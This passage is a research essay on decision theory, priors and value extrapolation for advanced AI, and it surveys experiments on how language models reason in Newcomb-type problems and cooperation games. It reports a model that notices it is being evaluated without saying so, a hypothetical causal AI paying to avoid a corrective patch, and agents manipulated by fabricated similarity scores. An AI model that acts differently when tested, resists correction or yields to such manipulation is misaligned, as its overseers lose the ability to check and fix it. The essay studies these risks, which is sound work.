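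The hope is that an AI that reasons fairly legitimately will get better at it, correcting its errors instead of multiplying them. Nobody has yet made this argument rigorous. That would require a measure of how close an AI is to legitimate reasoning, chosen so that an AI that was close enough couldn't go catastrophically wrong. According to the post, this will be difficult because an AI that avoided many forms of manipulation but missed a few could still cause a catastrophe. The AI would also need good reason to trust its trainers, even though they would sometimes make mistakes.

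One commenter replied that people have conflicting ideas of good reasoning, and that if they used those ideas to improve themselves, they could reach conclusions unacceptable to each other. Another thought that legitimacy belonged inside CEV, as part of what extrapolation means. That seems right, since asking what people would want if they thought better assumes a standard of better thinking.

### Human errors and the habit of noticing them

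An AI that learns how to reason from people learns from people who make mistakes, disagree and manipulate one another. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict each other even within a single tradition. Designers seem to have to impose one tradition on everybody, have the AI reproduce the whole range of views, or find some compromise, and he found none of these options attractive. An AI that reproduced the whole range would still have to decide what to do in Newcomb's problem.

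But people also notice mistakes, and an AI could learn that habit from them. Bentham's Bulldog points out that serious philosophers once accepted logical positivism, the view that only claims we can verify are meaningful, and that philosophers now know it is false. A speaker in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether AIs naturally form a concept of good, says the most efficient way for an AI to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts and "correcting" them by finding more coherent explanations. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports that davidad, a program director at the British research funder ARIA, holds a similar view. He thinks some existing AIs are already aligned enough that further reflection would probably keep them aligned. Neither view is based on tests with questions like Maria's.

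People usually notice an error because something surprises them. A commenter on Dai's 2019 essay compared philosophical confusion to seeing a coin land tails after 1,000 heads. A Bayesian who had been nearly certain that the coin always landed heads would become much less sure how it worked and start exploring other explanations. An AI that learned this habit could catch contradictions and failed predictions. But no observation will contradict its forecast for year 600, and a bias shared by everyone it learned from might not produce a contradiction either. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, in which case an AI that started from the wrong place would still be wrong.

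Training could also weaken the habit. The Forethought podcast raised the concern that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre. If Maria would decide in year 600 that bacteria matter, a rater today would probably mark that conclusion as a mistake. An AI trained on such ratings might learn to stop reasoning whenever it approached an unfamiliar conclusion.

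In a June 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs would inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He had earlier described one narrow way such a gap could still lead to a pause in AI development, which would require the AIs themselves to realize that they were bad at philosophy and understand why that was dangerous. He expected them to lack this understanding by default, but thought this might be somewhat easier to fix than their weakness in philosophy.

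## How trained language models reason about decision problems

Training gives a language model habits of reasoning, even though nobody writes a prior or a decision theory into it. Researchers have measured some of these habits by asking models about Newcomb's problem, having them play games against one another, and checking whether their probabilities are consistent with one another.

### The Newcomb-type dataset

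In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what its copies or a predictor will do. The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have right answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a particular case. The other 130 test attitudes on questions that experts disagree about, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

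Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. The best models therefore know what each theory recommends, but we can't infer from their scores which theory they would follow.

The 2024 study also found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. Anthropic later found a similar trend among its own models, which *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on one of the company's safety reports, describes as nearly a straight line. More capable models may reason better and so find the better theory, or they may have absorbed more of the online writing on decision theory, where one-boxing is a common view. The trend alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a model learns the arguments and their conclusions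 from the same texts.

The attitude score measures agreement with evidential decision theory, but it often can't distinguish this from agreement with UDT, which gives the same answer on most of the questions. So does functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. One of the dataset's makers reviewed 17 attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. All three theories gave the same answer on 13 of them, and only two clearly separated ordinary evidential reasoning from updateless reasoning. That distinction matters for threats, because an evidential agent may pay a distant blackmailer whom an updateless agent would refuse. The makers tentatively plan to add questions that measure it.

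Some attitude questions also measure views unrelated to decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to favor causal decision theory, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This is scored as the causal answer, but it may instead reflect a view that assistants have no such duty.

When asked outright, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory (FDT) in 100 out of 100 samples, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a forum post about an experiment on a third model.

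### Smaller stakes and Sleeping Beauty

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, gave the standard puzzles to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. About 39% of professional philosophers took both boxes in a 2020 survey that the post cites.

The models were then asked whether they would change their answer if box B could hold only $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Grok 4 calculated the same figures and still took one box. Causal, evidential and updateless reasoning all favor taking both boxes in this version, although the post calls Grok's answer more principled. Grok seems to have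 kept the familiar answer even though the reason for it no longer applied.

All seven models were also "thirders" about Sleeping Beauty. In this puzzle, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. Thirders say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third. This answer follows from the self-indication assumption, which favors worlds with more observers in one's position. If the models applied that assumption to themselves, they would be easy targets for a simulation attack, but the post didn't test whether they do. Their thirder view may not be firm either, since Claude sometimes switched to a rival answer, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts and some coaxing.

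All the models that answered a question about the smoking lesion chose to smoke, though Kimi had low confidence. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT, but defenders of evidential decision theory argue that their theory also permits smoking. The author ran each prompt only a few times and says that asking the models for "personal" answers may have influenced their responses.

### Cooperation between similar models

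A model that says it would take one box might still act differently when it has something to gain. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models choose moves in games. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points and said that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. The researchers varied this percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten samples at each level.

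When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never at 0% to always at 100%, becoming complete somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero |
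| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

Many of the models treated the similarity score as the probability s that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. The expected payoff is then 2s for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so a model should cooperate when s is above 50%. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and for a lone defector to 6 lowers this threshold to 20%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower similarity. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten made little difference, as the calculation predicts.

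GPT 5.4 mini gave the usual causal argument for defecting and expected a player who reasoned the same way to defect too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave this argument when the similarity was 100%. It seems to have taken "identical" to mean that the other player would also defect.

The researchers used another model to classify the reasons the models gave in writing. Self-interest was important at every level of similarity, and concern for the players' combined score was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will probably reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The models apparently cooperated because they expected it to raise their own scores.

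Cooperation was harder in a three-player game where each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pot. At 50% similarity to each of the others, a player who contributes can expect both to join in only 25% of the time. Gemini still contributed at high rates from 60% similarity upward, but DeepSeek and Gemma never went above 42%, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Similarity scores mattered mainly when they were low, which discouraged models from risking the stag. In Chicken, almost any score made most models swerve more often. In a pricing game where each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, Gemma kept its price high only at 100% similarity, and then about 60% of the time.

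Wording also affected some models, although telling a model that the other player is 20% different should have the same effect as telling it that the player is 80% similar. When the prompt described difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude never cooperated, while Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed their behavior.

### A similarity score based on coin tosses

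In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the similarity score came from. The sources included tests of morality, personality and expert knowledge, as well as coin tosses and die rolls unrelated to either player. The models cooperated at about the same rate whatever the source. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated roughly 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%.

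The researchers also measured real similarity between the five models, either by counting how often two models gave the same answers to questions from an existing test or by showing one model the other's answers and reasoning and asking it to judge how similar they were. They then gave the models the scores before a prisoner's dilemma. An average payoff of 1 would mean that everyone defected, and 2 that everyone cooperated.

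| Source of the score | Payoff with counted agreement | Payoff with the models' own judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-type dataset | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

When similarity was scored by counting matching answers on Humanity's Last Exam, the models defected almost every time because their answers often differed. When they judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, they rated themselves much more alike and cooperated far more. They were better at working out what a similarity score implied than at judging whether it was accurate.

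This is a serious weakness in any AI that reasons about copies or predictors. Both evidential and updateless reasoning depend on how closely another agent's choice is linked to one's own, so an AI that believed a false claim about that link would choose badly even with a sound decision theory. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate AI agents.

The results may not apply to other models. The researchers chose models partly to limit costs and ran most experiments at low reasoning effort. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a model's cooperation rate. If the true rate were 70%, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points. Kundu and colleagues add that future models may examine the basis for a score more critically.

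### Training that changes a model's decision theory

A company could change a model's decision theory without meaning to. The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever reasoning earned a high score. Kimi K2.6 played 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. Each gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, that stallholder gets 2 and the other loses 1.

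For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and rewarded those that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 answers are "hold" and four are "slash". The "hold" answers average 0.47, the "slash" answers 1.6, and the whole group 0.75. Training therefore makes slashing more likely, until every copy slashes and scores 0, although every copy would score 1 if they all held.

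After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way, a net change in about 32% of the answers that had been purely evidential. In 18 of 20 samples after training, Kimi agreed that cooperating with a copy was irrational, which it had never done before training.

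However, the new view depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, Kimi said no in all 20 samples both before and after training. In its written reasoning, it reasoned its way to agreeing with most of the forum's users. Such a model may not have a single opinion about decision theory, since mentioning a community's name was enough to bring back the old answer.

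The post presents the experiment only as proof that this effect can happen. Companies are unlikely to train models on prisoner's dilemmas between copies, and the pressure toward causal reasoning may be much weaker when models learn to work with other agents in more varied settings. Later training might also reverse the change. But training with other agents could run for far more than 70 steps, and nobody has a good estimate of the effect at that scale.

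### Probabilities that contradict one another

People can check an AI's forecasts about Maria for contradictions even if they don't know what she would conclude. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) describe a method that would suit this because it doesn't require knowing what actually happened. They asked models for the probabilities of related stock market events, then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. No such profit is possible if the probabilities are consistent. They found substantial inconsistency, especially among events with many logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it about ten times worse.

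*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

For example, a model might give a 50% chance that Maria will study animal minds, an 80% chance that she will endorse closing the farms if she does, and a 40% chance if she doesn't. To be coherent, it should then give a 60% chance that she will endorse closing them. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent incoherence was limited to particular questions and was unrelated to how long a model reasoned, but it was a sign that the model's answers were wrong.

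This would give designers a useful warning, though a model could pass the test and still be wrong about Maria. The two Bayesian AIs that started at 1% and 50% in the earlier example were both perfectly consistent.

Models also had trouble revising their probabilities. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models evidence that varied in relevance and reliability. The models raised their confidence properly when the evidence was true but broke other Bayesian rules when it was not, and strong evidence could make them confident without making them accurate. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) found that the models of the time could not give coherent probabilities for claims whose truth is undetermined. Such claims are closer to the questions in value extrapolation.

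Cooper and colleagues test whether models are consistent on philosophical and other conceptual questions, for instance by checking that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. They also compare models' ratings of arguments with experts' ratings, which is the part of philosophy that Wei Dai thought machines might learn fairly well. In August 2026, the best models were still well below the ceiling on both tests.

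### Stated answers and human oversight

A model's stated probability may not be the one it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in medical diagnosis problems and derived conditions under which the stated probabilities could not be any rational agent's true beliefs. A model's answer may also leave out information the model has. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent probabilities from models' internal representations by requiring the estimates to obey the laws of probability. An AI's forecast about Maria could therefore be worse than its internal representations would allow.

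The form of a question also matters. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked models to solve probability problems and to judge someone else who gave the statistically correct answer. The title refers to a human tendency to condemn others for such answers when they seem socially unacceptable. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared how 20 models chose between gambles when the prompt stated the odds and when the models had to learn them from past outcomes. They found that models trained for reasoning differed from those trained for conversation. An AI extrapolating human values would rarely be given the odds.

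Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, which it published in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude to generally put human oversight ahead of its other aims for now, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This safeguard covers errors in reasoning as well as in values, and it doesn't depend on the models reasoning well. But people can correct only the errors they notice, and they can't easily correct a model's view of the Sleeping Beauty problem when they disagree about the right answer themselves.

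The alignment tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 include a decision theory evaluation, so a shift like Kimi's might show up there. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 was aware of being evaluated at significant rates and didn't always put this into words. Newcomb's problem is easy to recognize as a test, and a model might answer it differently from an unfamiliar problem with the same structure that came up during its work.

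## Which errors get corrected: the machinery compared with values

People can correct only the mistakes they notice, so it would help if an AI found and fixed some of its own. Bostrom hoped that an AI would do this if its designers got close enough at the start. The table shows how far an AI could repair the faults in the earlier examples without outside help.

| Fault | Would experience reveal it? | Would the AI want to repair it? | Would harm come first? |
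|---|---|---|---|
| A prior that gives the truth a low probability | Yes, if the AI can check its predictions | Yes | Only if the AI acts too early |
| A prior that gives the truth zero probability | No | No | Yes, and it could be permanent |
| A malign prior that predicts Maria's report from the sealed room | Yes, after a year | Yes | Yes, because the designers act before then |
| A prior inside the goal, as in Christiano's 2012 definition and QACI | Perhaps | No | Yes, and it could be permanent |
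| A poor forecast of Maria's views in year 600 | No | Yes, but it wouldn't know that the forecast was poor | Yes |
| An anthropic rule that convinces the AI it is a copy | No, because copies see the same things | Probably not | Yes, if someone exploits it |
| Unbounded expected value in Pascal's mugging | No, because the AI expects most long shots to fail | No | Yes |
| Causal decision theory | Yes, because it wins less money | Only in part | Yes, if a predictor already has its code |
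| An updateless policy based on a bad prior | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong values | Perhaps, if people object | No | Yes, and it could be permanent |

Only the fault in the first row is easy to tolerate. The AI would also want to correct the malign prior, but it might do so too late. Several of the other faults closely resemble wrong values. Still, there are serious arguments that errors in reasoning are easier to tolerate than errors in values.

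### The case for forgiving machinery

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that an AI's abilities will generalize to new situations further than its alignment will. An AI learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many tasks, because the same simple logic underlies all of them. If it reasons badly, its plans fail, but nothing similar pulls its goals toward ours. It could therefore become excellent at reasoning while pursuing almost any goal.

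His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants. Humans became clever enough to pursue that goal deliberately, but they invented condoms instead. Soares says that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they don't want to stop enjoying food and eat only as much as reproduction requires.

This is a good argument about the reasoning an AI needs for physics or engineering, because an engineer who gets the load on a bridge wrong will eventually find out. But an AI could build excellent bridges with either answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, and even if it were wrong about what Maria thinks in year 600.

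The contrast with values also depends on how much people supervise the AI. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) compares Soares's claim with the opposite claim that alignment generalizes further than abilities do, and traces the dispute partly to different assumptions about the AI's autonomy and human supervision. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic. While people supervise an AI, they can penalize bad values as well as bad predictions, so the difference matters most once it acts alone.

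A second argument is that inconsistent reasoning wastes resources. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. To this person, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 60 cents and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 70 cents. Anyone who buys both at those prices spends $1.30 and gets back $1. An AI has a reason to correct this error whatever it wants money for.

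But the AI could stop the loss by changing its figures to 60% and 40%, or to 30% and 70%. Consistency doesn't determine which figures are right, just as it doesn't determine which pizza topping someone should prefer. So this argument doesn't settle the prior any more than it settles values.

Christiano has argued that the goal itself can tolerate errors. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he advises against specifying values directly, with either a definition of a human mind or a description in language. Designers should use these rough descriptions to state an indirect goal, such as "do whatever it is that people want", and have the AI ask people when the time comes. He calls such goals "much less fragile". If an AI wrongly believed that Maria wanted every farm closed by spring, it could ask her and learn that she didn't.

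Asking people about their values corrects many of an AI's mistakes about them, but it relies on the AI's reasoning. The AI has to decide whether the person it asks is real, interpret her answer, and judge whether she would say the same after a thousand years of reflection. Christiano's point is a good reason to choose an indirect goal, but it doesn't show that the machinery behind the goal can tolerate errors.

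### What a causal agent turns itself into

Causal decision theory (CDT) looks like a fault that an AI would repair. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that a CDT agent would overwrite its own code to avoid using CDT in Newcomb's problem. However, the successor that a CDT agent would write, described in Arbital's *Son of CDT*, fixes only part of the fault.

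For example, suppose an AI that uses causal decision theory can rewrite itself at 7 p.m. and expects to play Newcomb's problem twice later that night, with two different predictors that are each right 99% of the time. One predictor read the AI's code at 6 p.m. and has already filled box B or left it empty. The other will read the AI's code at 8 p.m.

The rewrite will affect the 8 p.m. prediction, so the AI writes a rule to take only one box in that game.

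Nothing the AI does at 7 p.m. can change the earlier prediction. Taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whether or not box B is full, so for that game the AI writes a rule to take both. But the 6 p.m. predictor could work out from the old code what the new code would do, so she has almost certainly left box B empty.

| When the predictor reads the code | What the rewritten AI does | Average winnings | Average for an AI that always takes one box |
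|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | Takes both boxes | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 8 p.m. | Takes one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The rewritten AI wins about half as much as it could have. It acts as if it controls only things that its creation could have caused, regardless of when they happen. If a predictor works at midnight from an old copy of the code, the AI takes both boxes against her too. It would treat a distant civilization the same way if no signal from the AI had reached it. According to Arbital, any agents the AI creates will keep the same cut-off.

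A causal AI might even resist a better repair. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that if such an AI expected a demand like the one in the earlier example of a researcher with a computer virus, it might pay a significant sum to avoid a patch that would make it refuse. In that example, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million once the virus is out, so an AI that was sure the virus was coming would pay up to $50 million to avoid the patch.

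Evidential decision theory has similar trouble when agents rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an agent using functional decision theory would see no reason to change its theory in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent decides. That is an advantage, but it doesn't prove the theory is right, because an AI that wants only paperclips also sees no reason to change what it wants.

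People disagree about how much the fault in causal decision theory would matter. In 2018 Michael Cohen wrote that he was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence using causal decision theory would turn out well for humanity. Yudkowsky replied with a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. An agent with a theory like UDT could refuse any offer below $9.99, because it could predict that a causal agent proposing the split would rather keep a cent than get nothing. If the causal agent replaced itself with a new agent, the replacement would have the same weakness. Yudkowsky considered causal decision theory unsuitable for CEV, though perhaps good enough for a first system with a limited task.

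Cohen answered that the first superintelligence could stop any rival from arising. This might work on Earth but would not work against civilizations that already exist elsewhere, although an AI that never dealt with them might lose little.

### Priors as a kind of preference

Causal and evidential agents seem to rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant concluded that decision theory is probably more like values than like factual beliefs, and suggested that the choice of universal prior might be subjective too. Another replied that reasoners converge a great deal, but only within classes, such as reasoners whose priors don't rule out the truth.

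Wei Dai had already compared priors with values in 2009. His *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers what it could mean to give a probability to a whole possible world. The probability might be a belief about which world one is in. But before observing anything, there seems to be no reason to favor one world over another, and the probabilities can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal numbers don't add up to 1. The probability might instead measure how real each world is, like Leake's realityfluid, but then it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real.

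Another possibility is that every possible world is real and a probability expresses how much one cares about that world. This makes sense mathematically because an expected value multiplies each probability by a utility. Two AIs can therefore have different probabilities and different utilities and still agree on every choice, as in this example with two possible worlds.

| | Probability of each world | Value of helping Maria there | Probability × value |
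|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 80% and 20% | 10 and 10 | 8 and 2 |
| Second AI | 50% and 50% | 16 and 4 | 8 and 2 |

If the two AIs' other values all differ in the same proportions, nobody could tell from their choices whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters.

A reader objected that probability is about making predictions and has nothing to do with caring. On this view, the best prior is the one that turns out to give the highest probability to what happens. That seems right for tomorrow's weather, but it is less convincing for an AI that might be a copy, since the AI can't use any record of past predictions to find out whether it is one. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a more recent post that builds on work by Dai, Christiano and Carlsmith, considers several definitions of probability and argues that none really works.

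If a prior is partly a preference, the AI should take it from the people it serves rather than from a mathematical convention. The LessWrong participant who compared decision theory with values similarly suggested that an AI could avoid actions that rely on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and help them work out which theory they accept.

### Inferring values without feedback

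An AI that infers values from behavior needs a good prior, and designers may never find out that they chose a bad one. An early plan of this kind, similar to PreDCA, was to find the utility function that best explained a person's behavior. One critic thought the plan would fail because designers couldn't tell whether it had found the right values. They would therefore have to solve cognitive science, including decision theory and the "one true prior", on the first attempt.

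Maria says she cares about chickens but eats chicken at three meals in ten. She may care and sometimes give in to temptation, or she may not care and usually avoid chicken to please her friends. If both explanations predict chicken at 30% of meals, observing another thousand meals won't change their relative probabilities. The AI might then help her resist chicken or serve it to her, depending on its prior. Watching her eat alone might not help, because avoiding chicken to please her friends could have become a habit.

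The plan's author replied that if thousands of brilliant people studied a cooperative species of intelligent aliens for generations, they would presumably come to understand its values. They could then do the same for a second species and a third, much as scientists discover physical laws. The author argued that any reasonable way of automating their method should give similar enough results.

Those scholars would probably learn a great deal, but they would bring human ideas about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a strange taste. The AI would need some version of those ideas before it could copy the scholars. Christiano also doubted that people are imperfectly pursuing one fixed set of preferences. A person might contain several processes with different goals, and her preferences might change depending on the order in which she reflects on things.

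The critic thought predictions of short-term behavior were safer, because people can test them. An AI might also be able to infer values cautiously if designers chose a class of priors and the AI looked for actions that do tolerably well under all of them. This method would tolerate a bad prior in the class, as long as the class also contained a good one.

### Evidence, reflection and endorsement

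Evidence can correct a prior probability that is too low, a malign prior after Maria leaves the sealed room, and an inaccurate forecast of what people think after a week. Designers can accept fairly large errors of this kind if the AI avoids irreversible actions while it learns. Waiting helps because the AI will eventually see something it didn't expect.

Other errors never produce a surprise, so an AI can correct them only by reflection, and more data would not be enough. It might come to see that it should count copies differently, bound its utility function, or stop assuming that people change their minds at a constant rate for a thousand years. It would have to think of the right argument or hear it from someone, and then accept it.

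An AI may also endorse its own errors. The AI with a zero prior regards contrary evidence as misleading. Son of CDT considers it correct to take both boxes from the 6 p.m. predictor, and an updateless AI knowingly keeps paying agents that turned out not to exist. An AI with a prior inside its goal may understand exactly how that prior differs from the one Maria would choose, and not care. Greater intelligence would also make any of these AIs better at defending its error.

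Wrong values are usually endorsed errors, but not always. If an AI's goal is to do what people want, a wrong belief about what they want is an ordinary mistake that it has a reason to correct. Designers can treat parts of the machinery the same way. If people concluded that it should, an AI that defers to them about decision theory could give up causal reasoning completely, even when dealing with predictors who read its code years ago. Whether an AI corrects an error therefore depends more on whether it treats the matter as settled than on whether we call it a value or a part of its reasoning.

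Deference has limits. The AI still needs some prior and decision theory to begin with, and deference helps only if people's own reflection goes well.

### How much help people need to reflect

Wei Dai has described himself as more pessimistic than both Christiano and MIRI about two things. The first, which he called "metaphilosophical paternalism", is how much outside support and error correction people need before they can work out their real values. The second is whether an aligned AI could be as capable and efficient as an unaligned one. He expected an aligned AI to be less efficient because an AI with a human controller or a complex process of value extrapolation at its core has more parts to build and protect than a paperclip maximizer.

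In Dai's view, MIRI thought that people would need a lot of support and that providing it would be hard but probably not impossible. Christiano's 2012 definition had also given the simulated person a fairly safe place to think. His later proposals left people in a much more hostile environment, where they might have to evaluate messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure.

Dai thought that people's views tend to diverge when they have no experiments or proofs to check their ideas, as has happened in politics and religion. He guessed that it would take many decades to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to implement something like CEV, even after someone found a workable approach.

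Christiano replied with a thought experiment in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a sealed environment for 100 years, gathers resources, and then gives them control. The people wouldn't have to settle their values in that time, because they could answer a few questions and leave the rest for another 100 years. He thought even one person thinking for a day would be enough, as long as she could make some progress toward thinking better. The AI would need to understand what it means to keep people safe and give them control, but it wouldn't need to solve philosophy.

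Dai wanted a higher standard. The people would have to be able to solve every important problem eventually, and would have to leave enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely. He asked how many of them would vote to go back in after the first century.

He also worried about decisions that couldn't wait. Christiano had suggested that two groups with equal influence could compromise by flipping a coin for control of the future. Suppose they could instead split 100 galaxies equally, and the loser of the coin toss would keep only one. A group that values every galaxy equally is no worse off with the coin toss. But if the other group's utility is the logarithm of the number of galaxies it has, the toss is only as good for it as getting ten galaxies for certain. Its AI could give up most of what the group wanted by accepting a procedure that looked fair. Christiano thought simple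 methods would capture most of the gains from such bargains, and that people could work on bargaining separately from the problem of controlling AI.

MIRI's researchers had their own reasons for not leaving philosophy to an AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would answer them, not because the procedure would take too much computing. Soares still argued in 2025 that people can't hand their alignment research to AI. Christiano's side has moved toward the narrower technical questions that the Alignment Research Center studies.

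Dai sees a serious risk that an AI would get decision theory wrong by doing bad philosophy. He expects subtle mistakes, such as simulating another agent for too long and so giving that agent a reason to commit to a one-sided deal. He is not especially worried that an AI would choose causal decision theory or Son of CDT.

In November 2025, Dai wrote *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* and then *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he wants company leaders and policymakers to understand better. The list includes probability theory, decision theory, the nature of philosophical reasoning, and problems with Solomonoff induction, CEV and his own UDT. He thinks decision makers should assume there are important safety problems they can't yet see, and should not go ahead just because they have solved the visible ones.

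In more recent comments, Dai has called it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI without either solving these questions about philosophy or making AIs competent at it, even if the AIs accept correction. Training works best with plenty of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. AIs might therefore improve much faster at mathematics and at persuading people than at philosophy. They could even slow philosophy down by producing convincing bad arguments, and people might not notice. A Forethought podcast included a similar concern about whether people could tell if an AI were better at philosophy than any human.

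Dai wants a pause in AI development soon, so that people can work on these problems before AIs become more capable. But he has also pointed out that AI could speed up philosophy more than it speeds up science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results. He wasn't sure what this implied.
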